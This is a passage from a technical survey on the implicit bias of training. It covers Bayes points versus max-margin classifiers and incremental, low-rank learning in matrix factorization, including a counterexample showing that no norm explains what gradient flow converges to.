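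Σ ln(1 + e^(−w·x)) + ‖w‖²/(2s²)

The first term is the logistic loss, and the second comes from the prior. As s grows, the minimum of this sum tends to zero, because a separating vector of length √s has a penalty of 1/(2s) and a loss that also tends to zero. The loss at the mode must therefore tend to zero too, which requires the mode's length R to go to infinity.

Now compare the mode with the max-margin vector of the same length R. The penalties are equal, so the mode must have the lower loss, or at least no higher. Write γ for the mode's margin, γ* for the largest possible margin and n for the number of examples. Once the mode separates the data, its loss is at least ½e^(−Rγ), from its worst example alone. The max-margin vector's loss is at most n·e^(−Rγ*). Therefore

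γ ≥ γ* − ln(2n)/R

As R grows, the mode's margin approaches the maximum, and its direction approaches the max-margin direction.

The posterior mean instead points towards the Bayes point as s grows. If w = s·v, then v has a standard normal prior for every s. The probability of a correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−s·v·x)), which tends to 1 if v·x is positive and to 0 if it is negative. In the limit, the likelihood is therefore 1 if v fits the data and 0 otherwise, and the posterior on v is the prior restricted to vectors that fit. Their directions are uniform over the version space. The length of v is independent of its direction, so the mean of v points towards the center of mass of the version space, which is the Bayes point.

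For the two-point data the numbers are:

| Prior standard deviation s | Posterior mode | Angle of the mode | Angle of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (3.4, 1.7) | 27.1° | 45.4° |
| 100 | (7.2, 3.1) | 23.0° | 45.0° |
| 1,000 | (11.4, 4.5) | 21.4° | 45.0° |
| Limit | infinite length | 18.4° | 45° |

The mode follows almost the same path as gradient flow. At s = 1,000 the mode is at 21.4°, and gradient flow at time t = s² = 1,000,000 is at 21.1°. By s = 10, the mean is already close to its limit.

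The mode and the mean also differ greatly in length. At s = 1,000 the mode has length 12, while the mean is about (798, 798), which has length about 1,130. The mode is short because the Gaussian prior favors short vectors and a length of 12 is already enough to make the loss negligible. But only about one posterior sample in 13,000 is that short, because the region near the origin contains very little volume. In linear regression the mean and mode coincided because the posterior was symmetric around its mode. Here the posterior fills a cone with its tip at the origin, and the mode is near the tip.

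"Training finds the most probable weights" and "training finds the Bayesian prediction" are therefore different claims about logistic regression. The first is right in the limit of long training and a wide prior, but only if we measure probability by density over weights. The posterior over directions is uniform, so no single direction is most probable.

### Learning from a teacher

The inputs in the two-point example have unusually different lengths. A standard model from statistical physics gives a more typical comparison. In this model, a teacher (a linear classifier with N random weights) labels αN random inputs, and a student with N weights learns from them. The components of each input are independent with mean zero and variance one, so when N is large all inputs have nearly the same length. The weights are real numbers, and perceptrons with binary weights behave quite differently.

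For large N, and with many examples per weight, all the error rates fall in proportion to 1/α. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, give these values from earlier calculations:

| Classifier | Error rate | Examples needed to match the Bayes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes vote or Bayes point | 0.442/α | 1× |
| Max-margin | 0.5005/α | 1.13× |
| Gibbs (one posterior sample) | 0.625/α | 1.41× |

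With ten examples per weight, these formulas give error rates of about 4.4% for the Bayesian optimum, 5.0% for the max-margin classifier and 6.3% for a random sample. The max-margin classifier is about two-thirds of the way from a random sample to the Bayesian optimum.

The Gibbs error is √2 times the Bayes error. To see why, let q be the average inner product of two independent, unit-length posterior samples. Given the training data, the teacher is distributed like another sample, so the cosine of the angle between a sample and the teacher is q. The center of mass m satisfies m·m = q, and its inner product with the teacher is also q. The cosine of the angle between m and the teacher is therefore q/√q = √q. The error rate is proportional to the angle, and for small angles, taking the square root of the cosine divides the angle by √2.

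Buhot and colleagues also calculated how far the training points lie from the Bayes student's decision boundary. These distances determine how close the student is to each wall of the version space. The max-margin student has no training point closer than about 1.004/α. The Bayes student has a few points much closer than that, with no minimum distance in the large-N limit. Most of its points are farther away, and the most common distance is about 1.769/α. They conclude that the Bayes student lies near the boundary of the version space even though it is the center of mass, and they suggest the version space may be far from spherical. The teacher lies even closer to the boundary of the version space.

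The Bayes point's accuracy therefore does not come from a large margin. The max-margin classifier maximizes its distance from the nearest wall, but this keeps it closer to many of the other walls.

Gradient descent can also find the Bayes point if it minimizes a different loss. Buhot and colleagues derived one, whose exact formula depends on α, that becomes infinite when a training point reaches the boundary and falls quickly toward zero as points get farther away. Gradient descent on this loss reached the error rate that theory predicts for the optimum when it started inside the version space and rescaled the weights to a fixed length after each step.

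### Comparisons on real data

Both experiments on real data used a Gaussian kernel, which turns a linear classifier into a nonlinear one by transforming the inputs first. The kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of two transformed inputs. All transformed inputs have length 1, so differences in length can't explain the results.

Herbrich and colleagues estimated the Bayes point by simulating a billiard ball that bounces off the walls of the version space, and averaging its position along the path. They compared this estimate with a hard-margin SVM, which is the max-margin classifier for the transformed inputs, on 100 random splits of each of seven data sets. Minka (2001), in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, approximated the posterior with a Gaussian and used its mean, on 40 random splits of each of four of the same data sets. The test error rates, in percent, were:

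| Data set | SVM, Herbrich and colleagues | Bayes point, Herbrich and colleagues | SVM, Minka | Bayes point, Minka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 25.4 | 22.8 | 23.2 | 20.3 |
| Thyroid | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Ionosphere | 11.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 9.9 |
| Sonar | 15.4 | 15.9 | 12.9 | 14.0 |
| Diabetes | 33.1 | 32.0 | – | – |
| Waveform | 13.0 | 12.1 | – | – |
| Banana | 16.2 | 15.1 | – | – |

The Bayes point had a lower error rate than the SVM on every data set except Sonar, where the SVM did better in both experiments. This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, because the true labeling rule of a real data set may not resemble a draw from the prior. Herbrich and colleagues warn that their significance tests assume independent splits, while the 100 splits reuse the same data.

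The Bayes point's advantage over the SVM shrinks when both classifiers are allowed some training errors, as SVMs usually are in practice. Herbrich and colleagues allowed errors by adding a constant to the diagonal of the training kernel matrix. This makes the training inputs closer to orthogonal in feature space and the version space more regular, so the center of its largest inscribed ball moves towards its center of mass. On a toy problem and the Heart dataset, the best SVM with this change came close to the best Bayes point.

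The Bayes point did no better than the SVM on two large sets of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.46% on MNIST, against 1.4% for the SVM, and 4.73% on USPS, against 4.6%. But Herbrich and colleagues averaged only ten classifiers per digit, training each with a simple learning algorithm that saw the examples in a different order. The average of ten classifiers may be far from the true center of mass, so these results are weak evidence about the Bayes point itself.

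### Can a large margin produce a Bayes point?

Bernstein and colleagues argue for a closer connection between margins and Bayesian averaging. They consider kernel interpolation, which finds the function with the smallest kernel norm whose output on every training input equals the label, +1 or −1. If every training example is a support vector, this function is the max-margin classifier.

The matching Bayesian model is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal, with the kernel as their covariance. Conditioning on the training labels discards every function that gives some training input the wrong sign. The average of the remaining functions is the Bayes point, and it is exactly a kernel interpolator. It interpolates the average outputs of the remaining functions on the training inputs, not the labels +1 and −1, and these averages can differ in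 size from one input to another.

These averages are hard to compute, so Bernstein and colleagues replace the posterior with a simpler one, in which the outputs on the training inputs are independent and have equal variance before they are conditioned to match the signs of the labels. The average outputs then have the same signs as the labels and are all the same size, so interpolating them gives the same classifier as interpolating the labels. In this sense, ordinary kernel interpolation is the Bayes point of the simplified posterior.

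On the two-point data with a plain linear kernel, the substitution turns the Bayes point into the max-margin classifier. Interpolating the labels gives w = (1, 1/3), at 18.4°, which is the max-margin classifier. In the true posterior, the average output on (0, 3) is three times that on (1, 0), because the input is three times as long. Interpolating outputs in this ratio gives equal weights, at 45°, which is the Bayes point.

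Making all the inputs the same length removes the problem in this example, but not in general. In the sliver example all three inputs have length 1, and interpolating the labels again gives the max-margin direction, at 15.6°. Under the true posterior with standard normal weights, the average outputs are about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.80. The first two are small because their inputs are nearly opposite, so a weight vector that gives one a large output tends to give the other the wrong sign. In the original data, before multiplying by the labels, such a pair would be two similar inputs with different labels. The approximation is therefore least reliable near the decision boundary, where such pairs occur.

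Bernstein and colleagues tested the idea by classifying MNIST digits as even or odd. The kernel interpolator's error rate almost exactly matched that of a vote among 100,000 functions drawn from the posterior, and both did much better than single draws. But the true posterior was too hard to work with, so they drew the functions from the simplified one. The result supports replacing a vote with an average, but the experiment didn't test the simplification.

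Extending the argument to neural networks requires further assumptions. An infinitely wide network with random weights is a Gaussian process. If its L layers have weights of scale σ, its outputs scale like σ^L. Bernstein (2023), in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, considers the networks whose training outputs are exactly γ times the labels. As γ/σ^L goes to infinity, the remaining randomness becomes negligible relative to the outputs, and nearly all of these networks compute the same classifier as the kernel interpolator. But networks with such large outputs are extremely rare under the prior, even among those that label the training data correctly, so the result doesn't imply that classifiers with a large margin fill most of the version space.

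In experiments with finite networks, a single network trained to a large margin performed about as well as a vote among 501 networks trained to small margins. Bernstein describes the match as "similar (though not identical)". The 501 networks came from a variant of gradient descent, so they are not known to be posterior samples, and the Bayesian average could still be a different classifier from the large-margin network. The experimenters set the margin themselves, by training the large-margin network to fit labels of +100 and −100, so we can't infer from this result whether ordinary training would reach a margin that large.

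## Why does matrix factorization from a small start learn one rank at a time?

When a model multiplies several weight matrices together, gradient descent from small weights learns the strongest component of the data first, fits it almost completely, and only then makes visible progress on the next. This happens because the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrices as factors, so components that are already large grow faster than small ones. The effect disappears if the weights start large.

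### Filling in a matrix

In matrix completion, we observe some entries of an unknown matrix and try to predict the rest. The entries might be ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each film. Prediction requires some assumption about the matrix, usually that it has low rank. A rank-one matrix has entries of the form uᵢvⱼ, so one number per user and one per film determine every rating. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to it.

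Suppose we observe three entries of a symmetric 2×2 matrix, all equal to 1, and want to predict the bottom-right entry:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | ? |

If we train the four entries directly, the gradient for the missing entry is always zero because the loss doesn't depend on it, so the entry keeps its initial value. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, as in linear regression. This solution predicts 0 for the missing entry, whereas the only rank-one completion has a 1 there.

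Matrix sensing generalizes this problem. Each observation is a weighted sum of the unknown matrix's entries, and matrix completion is the case where each sum picks out one entry.

Matrix factorization replaces the trained matrix W with a product of N trained matrices:

W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁

Matrix factorization writes a matrix W as a product of N matrices, which is a neural network of depth N with no activation function. If the factors have dimensions as large as W's, the product can equal any matrix of that size, so the factorization doesn't restrict the rank. But it changes the gradient, because each entry of a factor affects many entries of W. Fitting the observed entries therefore also changes the missing ones.

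### How fast each singular value grows

Any matrix W is a sum of rank-one pieces σuvᵀ, where the vectors u are perpendicular to each other and of length 1, and so are the vectors v. The nonnegative numbers σ are the singular values of W, and the rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values.

The analysis is simplest when the factors start balanced, meaning that Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ for each neighboring pair. All N factors then have the same singular values, and their singular vectors line up, so each factor contributes a = σ^(1/N) to a singular value σ of the product. *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network* (Menon, 2024) explains that gradient flow preserves balance. For two scalar factors p and q, the gradients are the same multiple of q and p respectively, so p² − q² never changes. Factors that start near zero are always approximately balanced.

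Let g be the rate at which the loss falls as σ increases. Raising the share a in one factor by a small ε raises σ by a^(N−1)ε, so gradient flow increases that share at the rate a^(N−1)g. This in turn raises σ at the rate a^(N−1) · a^(N−1)g. Adding up the contributions of all N factors gives

dσ/dt = N a^(2N−2) g = N σ^(2−2/N) g

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proves that this equation holds for any balanced start and any smooth enough loss, even while the singular vectors rotate. *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network* (Menon and Yu, 2025) explains the same factor geometrically, as an eigenvalue of the linear map that converts the gradient with respect to the product matrix into the product's movement.

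At depth one the factor is 1, so the size of a singular value has no effect on its speed. At depth two the factor is 2σ, so a singular value of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than one of 1 if g is the same for both. Under the same condition, it moves about 460 times more slowly at depth three and 1,000 times more slowly at depth four. At depth two or more, a singular value of exactly zero never moves.

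### A target with singular values 3 and 1

Take a depth-two factorization and suppose that we observe every entry of a target with singular values 3 and 1. The loss is half the squared error, the singular vectors already match the target's, and both singular values start at 0.000001. For a singular value s whose target is m, the loss falls at the rate g = m − s, so

ds/dt = 2s(m − s)

This is the equation for logistic growth. While s is small it grows like e^(2mt), and it levels off as it approaches m. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, use this case as a warm-up for their general theorem. With a start at s₀, the exact solution is

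s(t) = m / (1 + (m/s₀ − 1)e^(−2mt))

It reaches m/2 at t = ln(m/s₀ − 1)/(2m), which is about 2.5 for the larger singular value and 6.9 for the smaller. The last column of the table gives the effective rank, a continuous version of rank. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are normalized to sum to 1.

| Time t | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value | Effective rank |
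|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 | 1.09 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

At t = 4 the product is nearly the best rank-one approximation to the target. The loss has dropped from 5 to about 0.5 and hardly changes for a while. The smaller singular value still has an error of almost 1, but its gradient is tiny because the singular value itself is tiny.

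The matrix with singular values 3 and 0 is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill. The zero matrix is another saddle point, so training moves from near the zero matrix to near this one before it reaches the target. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, or incremental learning.

With a smaller start, gradient descent stays near each saddle for longer, and with greater depth, the singular values are learned at more sharply separated times. The next table shows when each singular value reaches half its target, and how large the smaller one is when the larger one reaches that point.

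| Depth | Starting value | Larger reaches 1.5 | Smaller reaches 0.5 | Smaller value when larger is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 2.30 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 | 0.00014 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.35 | 3.77 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 33.1 | 99.1 | 0.0000033 |

At depth one, there is no waiting period, and both singular values get halfway to their targets at the same time. At depth two, small singular values grow exponentially, at percentage rates that depend on their targets but not on their size. If both start at 0.000001, the one with the smaller target grows about 144-fold by the time the other gets halfway. At depth three and above, the percentage growth rate also increases with size, and the one with the smaller target grows only about 3-fold by the time the other gets halfway.

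The difference between depths is greatest when the targets are close together. With targets of 3 and 2.9, keeping the second component below 0.01 until the first is halfway to its target requires a starting value of about 10⁻⁷⁴ at depth two, but only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at depth three. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) states that, in general, learning one component at a time requires an exponentially small start at depth two but only a polynomially small one in deeper models.

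### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Interest in this bias began with experiments in which the factors were large enough to represent any matrix. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues tried to recover a symmetric 50×50 matrix of rank two from 300 random measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 independent entries. Gradient descent on the matrix itself fitted the measurements but recovered the matrix poorly. Gradient descent on a factorization UUᵀ, from a small start, recovered it well, even when U was a full 50×50 matrix.

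They also noticed that the solutions had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Minimizing this sum favors matrices with few nonzero singular values, much as minimizing the ℓ₁ norm favors vectors with few nonzero entries. They conjectured that as the learning rate and the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient descent on a full-size factorization converges to the solution with the minimum nuclear norm.

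Gunasekar and colleagues proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair. Such matrices share a set of eigenvectors, so from a start proportional to the identity, the flow changes only the solution's eigenvalues. The problem then reduces to regression with squared weights, which leads to the minimum ℓ₁ norm, as in the diagonal network with a tiny α.

They had numerical evidence for the general case. They tested nearly every problem of completing a 3×3 matrix from four observed entries, using 15 patterns of observed entries and 10,000 sets of values for each. Most solutions had close to the minimum nuclear norm when the starting norm was 0.00001 or 0.001. This tendency was weaker when the starting norm was 1.

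On a standard set of about 100,000 film ratings, the factorization's nuclear norm was 8,876, above the minimum of 8,391. Yet its test error was lower, at 0.263 against 0.288 for the minimum-norm solution. Training the matrix directly gave a test error of 1.000. Gunasekar and colleagues saw similar gaps in some of their simulations and suggested that the cause might be the finite start, numerical error, or a flaw in the conjecture. Li, Luo and Lyu later found a counterexample to the conjecture.

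Arora and colleagues tested the effect of depth by completing random 100×100 matrices of rank five and ten, drawing the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. With many observed entries, factorizations of depth two, three and four all recovered the matrix. With few, depths three and four were much more accurate than depth two, and their solutions had a lower effective rank. Depths three and four gave nearly identical results. A smaller start reduced the effective rank at depth two but had no visible effect at depth three, as one would expect from the singular-value equation.

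### A greedy search

When we observe only part of the target, the singular vectors can rotate during training, and the singular values no longer follow separate equations. Li and colleagues showed that gradient flow on UUᵀ still raises the rank step by step, under certain conditions. They compared it with an algorithm that they named Greedy Low-Rank Learning:

1. Begin with the zero matrix, and find the direction u for which adding a small multiple of uuᵀ lowers the loss fastest.
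2. Add a tiny column in that direction to the factor U, and train all the columns until the gradient vanishes.
3. If adding another rank-one piece would still lower the loss, find the best direction and repeat.

The first phase resembles the power method for finding eigenvectors. Near zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the product matrix is almost constant, so each direction in U grows exponentially at its own rate. If the start is small enough, the fastest-growing direction dominates long before U is large enough to change the gradient. Any such start that overlaps with this direction therefore leads to nearly the same rank-one path. In linear regression, by contrast, training leaves unchanged the part of the starting weights that the data don't constrain.

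The proof for this phase requires that some direction away from zero lowers the loss, and that one direction lowers it strictly faster than any other. If the rank-one path ends at a global minimum of the loss, gradient flow from a vanishingly small start ends there too, provided the loss is smooth enough. The 2×2 example with three observed 1s satisfies these conditions. Apart from zero, rank-one training can stop only at u = (1, 1) and u = (−1, −1), and both put a 1 in the missing entry. The factorization therefore fills in a 1, while training the matrix entries directly from zero leaves a 0.

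Li and colleagues prove the later phases only under the assumption that the flow approaches each saddle with enough overlap with the next escape direction. They expect this to hold in typical problems but leave its justification to future work. In experiments, they ran gradient descent on a 20×20 matrix of rank three with 30% of the entries observed, using 20 random starts at each scale. Its path came closer to the greedy path as the scale of the start shrank. For deeper factorizations, they proved the first phase only for starts proportional to the identity.

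### Why the search can miss the lowest rank

A greedy search chooses the direction that lowers the loss fastest from its current point, and it never starts over at the same rank. Even under the theorem's conditions, the point it reaches before adding a rank is only a local minimum among matrices of that rank. The search adds a rank even though another matrix of the same rank might fit the data perfectly.

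A search can also stop too early at a saddle. Suppose we observe only the diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix, 3 and 1. Setting both off-diagonal entries to √3 ≈ 1.73 gives a rank-one solution. The greedy search first fits the 3, with the second diagonal entry still at zero. It then adds a separate direction to fit the 1 and ends at the diagonal matrix, which has rank two.

Gradient flow from random weights also misses the rank-one solution here. The diagonal entries of UUᵀ are the squared lengths of the rows of U, and the off-diagonal entry is the inner product of the two rows. The loss depends only on the lengths, so training never changes the angle θ between the rows. The flow ends with √3 cos θ in the off-diagonal positions, which gives a rank-one matrix only if the rows started out exactly parallel or opposite. For random rows this has probability zero, however small the start. (The example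 falls outside the conditions for the later phases, because the first stop is not a local minimum among rank-one matrices.)

More informative measurements rule out such failures. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Yuanzhi Li, Tengyu Ma and Hongyang Zhang that gradient descent on a full-size factorization recovers a low-rank matrix if the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property. This property requires the measurements to approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, so the problem behaves much as if we observed the target in full. Matrix completion doesn't satisfy it, because if a matrix's only nonzero entry is unobserved, all its measurements are zero. Arora and colleagues add that when there are enough measurements, the solutions with minimum rank and minimum nuclear norm coincide, so successful recovery can't show whether gradient descent is biased toward low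 rank or low nuclear norm.

### Nonlinear networks

The same mechanism operates in networks with activation functions. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, the gradient for a neuron's input weights is proportional to its output weight, and the gradient for its output weight scales with the size of its input weights. Zero is again a saddle point. From a small start, the neurons whose directions best match the labels grow exponentially faster than the rest.

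It is less clear how far the low-rank results extend. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, Razin (2024) proves that networks with polynomial activations are biased towards low rank. These networks correspond to factorizations of tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), and the relevant notion of rank depends on the architecture.

According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved saddle-to-saddle dynamics in some linear networks, and in two-layer nonlinear networks for specific kinds of training data. For homogeneous networks, they have also characterized the first saddle that gradient flow meets after leaving the origin. Proving the pattern for all of training, especially in deeper networks, is still an open problem.

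Much recent work therefore focuses on how training leaves a saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) concerns a low-rank bias in the first escape, and *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also addresses escape. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) propose more broadly that saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains a bias towards simple functions across several architectures.

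### What a large start loses

Suppose the product matrix starts with all its singular values near 100, and fitting the data changes them by at most 3. At depth two, the factor 2σ then stays between 194 and 206, so every component moves at almost the same speed. The product changes roughly as it would under direct training. The model fits the observed entries, but the unobserved ones stay close to their starting values, so it learns almost nothing about them. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime.

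*Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024) measured how the size of the starting weights affected test error in a factorized model for data made of long sequences. When the starting weights had a variance of 0.001 or 0.0001, gradient descent reached a test error slightly above that of the best possible Bayesian predictor. With a variance of 1, its error was much higher and matched that of a single posterior sample. In this model, gradient descent therefore needed a small start to do better than a random posterior sample.

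However, a small start makes training slower. In the depth-three example, the second component reaches its halfway point at time 3.8 when the starting value is 0.01, and at time 99 when it is 0.000001. If training stops before then, the result is nearly rank one even though the target has rank two. Stopping early can be useful when the later components would mostly fit noise, and *Bilinear Sequence Regression* found that it can lower the test error when the start is small.

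## Can any norm describe what matrix factorization learns?

No norm can describe what matrix factorization learns in every case. On one 2×2 matrix completion problem, gradient flow from about half of all balanced random starts makes every norm of the product matrix grow without limit while the matrix approaches rank one. From some of the other starts, the flow ends at or near the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

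### Two conjectures

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that matrix factorization started near zero minimizes the nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues conjectured that, for any norm or quasi-norm and any depth of two or more, some set of observed entries would make gradient descent reach a solution that does not minimize that norm. A separate counterexample for each norm would be enough to prove this.

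Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved a stronger result, in which three observations rule out every norm and quasi-norm as an explanation. They point out that this doesn't formally refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, which only covers cases where the solution converges to a finite limit. Li and colleagues later refuted the conjecture with a counterexample.

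### A matrix with no rank-one completion

The three observed entries are 1, 1 and 0:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the missing entry is w, the determinant of the completed matrix is w·0 − 1·1 = −1, so every completion has rank two. The singular values are (√(w² + 4) ± |w|)/2. Their product is always 1, so as one grows the other shrinks.

| Missing entry w | Nuclear norm | Smaller singular value | Effective rank |
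|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.62 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.20 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 0.01 | 1.001 |

Effective rank approaches 1 only as w goes to plus or minus infinity. Norms favor the opposite. Let E be the matrix with a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and let F be the completion with w = 0. Every completion is wE + F, and the triangle inequality gives

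‖wE + F‖ ≥ |w|·‖E‖ − ‖F‖

The right side grows without limit as |w| does, so any completion whose norm is close to the minimum has w in a bounded interval. The same argument works for a quasi-norm, except that the first term is divided by a constant.

The nuclear norm, the Euclidean norm and the spectral norm (the largest singular value) all have their minimum at w = 0. Other norms can have their minimum elsewhere, but always at a finite w. For example, if the entries of the matrix, read row by row, are a, b, c and d, then |a − 5b| + |b| + |c| + |d| is a norm, and it is smallest at w = 5.

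### The determinant cannot change sign

Under balanced gradient flow, a singular value changes more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At depth two, it equals its starting value times an exponential, so a singular value that starts positive can't reach zero in finite time. Razin and Cohen show that it can't at greater depths either. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values, so the determinant can't reach zero and therefore can't change sign.

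Every completion has determinant −1. If the product matrix starts with a positive determinant, it can approach the set of completions but never reach it. Write the product matrix during training as

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | w | b |
| Row 2 | c | d |

A positive determinant means wd > bc. As the loss falls, b and c approach 1 and d approaches 0, so |w| must exceed bc/|d|, which goes to infinity.

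The loss ℓ is half the sum of the three squared errors, so no single error is larger than √(2ℓ). Once ℓ is below ½, this gives

|w| > (1 − √(2ℓ))² / √(2ℓ)

At a loss of 0.01 the missing entry must exceed 5.2. At 0.0001 it must exceed 68.7, and at 0.000001 it must exceed 705.

The growth is slow in time. Suppose a depth-two factorization starts with a product matrix equal to a small multiple of the identity. The product then stays symmetric, so b = c, and gradient flow follows

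dw/dt = 2b(1 − b)

db/dt = (1 − b)(w + d) − bd

dd/dt = 2b(1 − b) − 2d²

Late in training, d is close to 1/w and 1 − b is close to 1/w². The first equation becomes dw/dt ≈ 2/w², which gives w ≈ (6t)^(1/3). The loss doesn't fall to 0.0001 until t ≈ 59,000, when w is about 71. A real run would therefore stop while the entry is still finite, and the entry's size would depend mostly on how long training lasted.

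### The theorem and its variations

For any depth of two or more, and any balanced start with a positive determinant, Razin and Cohen prove three bounds that hold throughout training:

- Every norm or quasi-norm of the product matrix is at least A/√ℓ − B, where A and B are positive constants that depend only on the norm.
- The effective rank is at most about 1 + 10√ℓ.
- The Euclidean distance to the nearest rank-one matrix is at most 3√2·√ℓ.

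At a loss of 0.0001, the nuclear norm of the product matrix is at least 62, its effective rank is at most 1.10, and it is within 0.043 of a rank-one matrix. The norm of the weights doesn't explain this result either. In a balanced depth-two factorization, the squared Euclidean norm of all the weights is exactly twice the nuclear norm of the product, so it also diverges.

The theorem describes what happens as the loss falls but doesn't guarantee that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen separately prove that it does for depth two when the product starts as the identity times a number between 0 and 1. For other starts, they rely on experiments.

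The condition on the determinant holds for half of random starts under many common distributions. If the entries of a square matrix are independent and symmetric around zero, negating one row leaves the distribution unchanged but flips the sign of its determinant, so both signs are equally likely. Shrinking the starting matrix doesn't change that sign, so a smaller start can't ensure that gradient flow minimizes any norm.

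The example still works if the lower-right entry is a nonzero ε instead of zero, with the other two observed entries still 1. If the determinant starts positive and the loss goes to zero, the missing entry must end up at least 1/|ε| in absolute value. With ε = 0.01 that is at least 100, while the completion with the smallest nuclear norm has a missing entry of 0.01. The missing entry doesn't have to diverge, but for any given norm, a small enough ε makes the endpoint's norm exceed the minimum by as much as one likes. This guaranteed gap shrinks as ε moves away from zero.

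Razin and Cohen also allow any nonzero values for the two off-diagonal entries, if the starting determinant has the same sign as their product. They extend the example to larger matrices by adding an identity block, with every entry observed except the top-left one. The missing entry still diverges, but the rank drops by only one, so a 100×100 matrix would approach rank 99. This version is therefore better evidence against explanations based on norms than for explanations based on low rank.

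### Starts with a negative determinant

When the product matrix starts with a negative determinant, its determinant already has the same sign as those of the completions, and the theorem no longer applies. The simplest case is a depth-two factorization whose product starts with a small number α in both off-diagonal positions and zeros on the diagonal. The diagonal entries stay at zero, and each off-diagonal entry b follows db/dt = 2b(1 − b), so it grows to 1. The flow ends at w = 0, the completion with the smallest nuclear norm and the largest effective rank.

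This start is unusually symmetric, but starts near it behave similarly. If the top-left entry begins at 0.1α instead of zero, solving the flow for very small α gives a final missing entry of about 0.036. The result depends on the ratio between the starting entries, which shrinking α does not change. So on the same data, gradient flow can minimize the nuclear norm from one tiny start, nearly minimize it from another, and drive it to infinity from a third.

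The probability of one half applies to balanced starts, but independent random factors behave differently at depth two. While the weights are tiny, each factor is the sum of a part that grows like e^t and a part that shrinks like e^(−t). Once the growing part dominates, the product has a negative determinant regardless of its initial sign, unless the growing part is singular. The growing part is singular for a balanced start with a positive determinant, but almost never for independent random factors. With random factors and a small enough start, the determinant therefore typically turns negative before the loss has changed much, and nothing then forces the missing entry to diverge.

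Razin and Cohen's analysis of slightly unbalanced starts is consistent with this. Gradient flow preserves the initial imbalance between the factors, and the paper's bounds still hold for a limited time, or until the missing entry is already large. Comparable guarantees require an exponentially smaller imbalance at depth two than at depth three or more. Gradient descent with a finite learning rate also creates some imbalance, even from a perfectly balanced start.

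### Experiments with matrices and tensors

Razin and Cohen ran gradient descent on the original example at depths two, three and four. They stopped each run when the loss fell below 0.0001 or after five million steps. They tried both balanced and independent random initial weights, and lowered the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights until further reductions made no visible difference.

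At every depth, the missing entry grew as the loss fell. All runs first followed the same curve, then left it at different points, and the entry then grew less. Greater depth, balanced factors, a smaller learning rate and a smaller initialization all made the entry grow more, with the largest difference between depths two and three. These runs confirm the mechanism but can't show how common divergence is, because the experimenters redrew each initialization until its determinant was positive, which took two attempts on average.

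They also tested whether the bias towards low rank extends from matrices to tensors. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms needed to write it as a sum of products of vectors. They generated random tensors of rank one and rank three, with sizes 8×8×8 and 8×8×8×8, and trained factorizations with enough terms to represent any tensor of that size. When the initial weights were small, gradient descent tended to find low-rank tensors, and making the weights smaller strengthened this tendency. It recovered the unobserved entries accurately, doing much better than a baseline that left them all at zero. Such a factorization is equivalent to a type of nonlinear convolutional network, for which Razin later proved a low-rank bias.

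### A single ReLU neuron

The matrix example rules out norms and quasi-norms as descriptions of the implicit bias. For a single ReLU neuron, Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, rule out every function of the weights except trivial ones that are constant away from zero. Training in their setting also ends at finite weights.

The proof starts from a family of datasets with three examples each:

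| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

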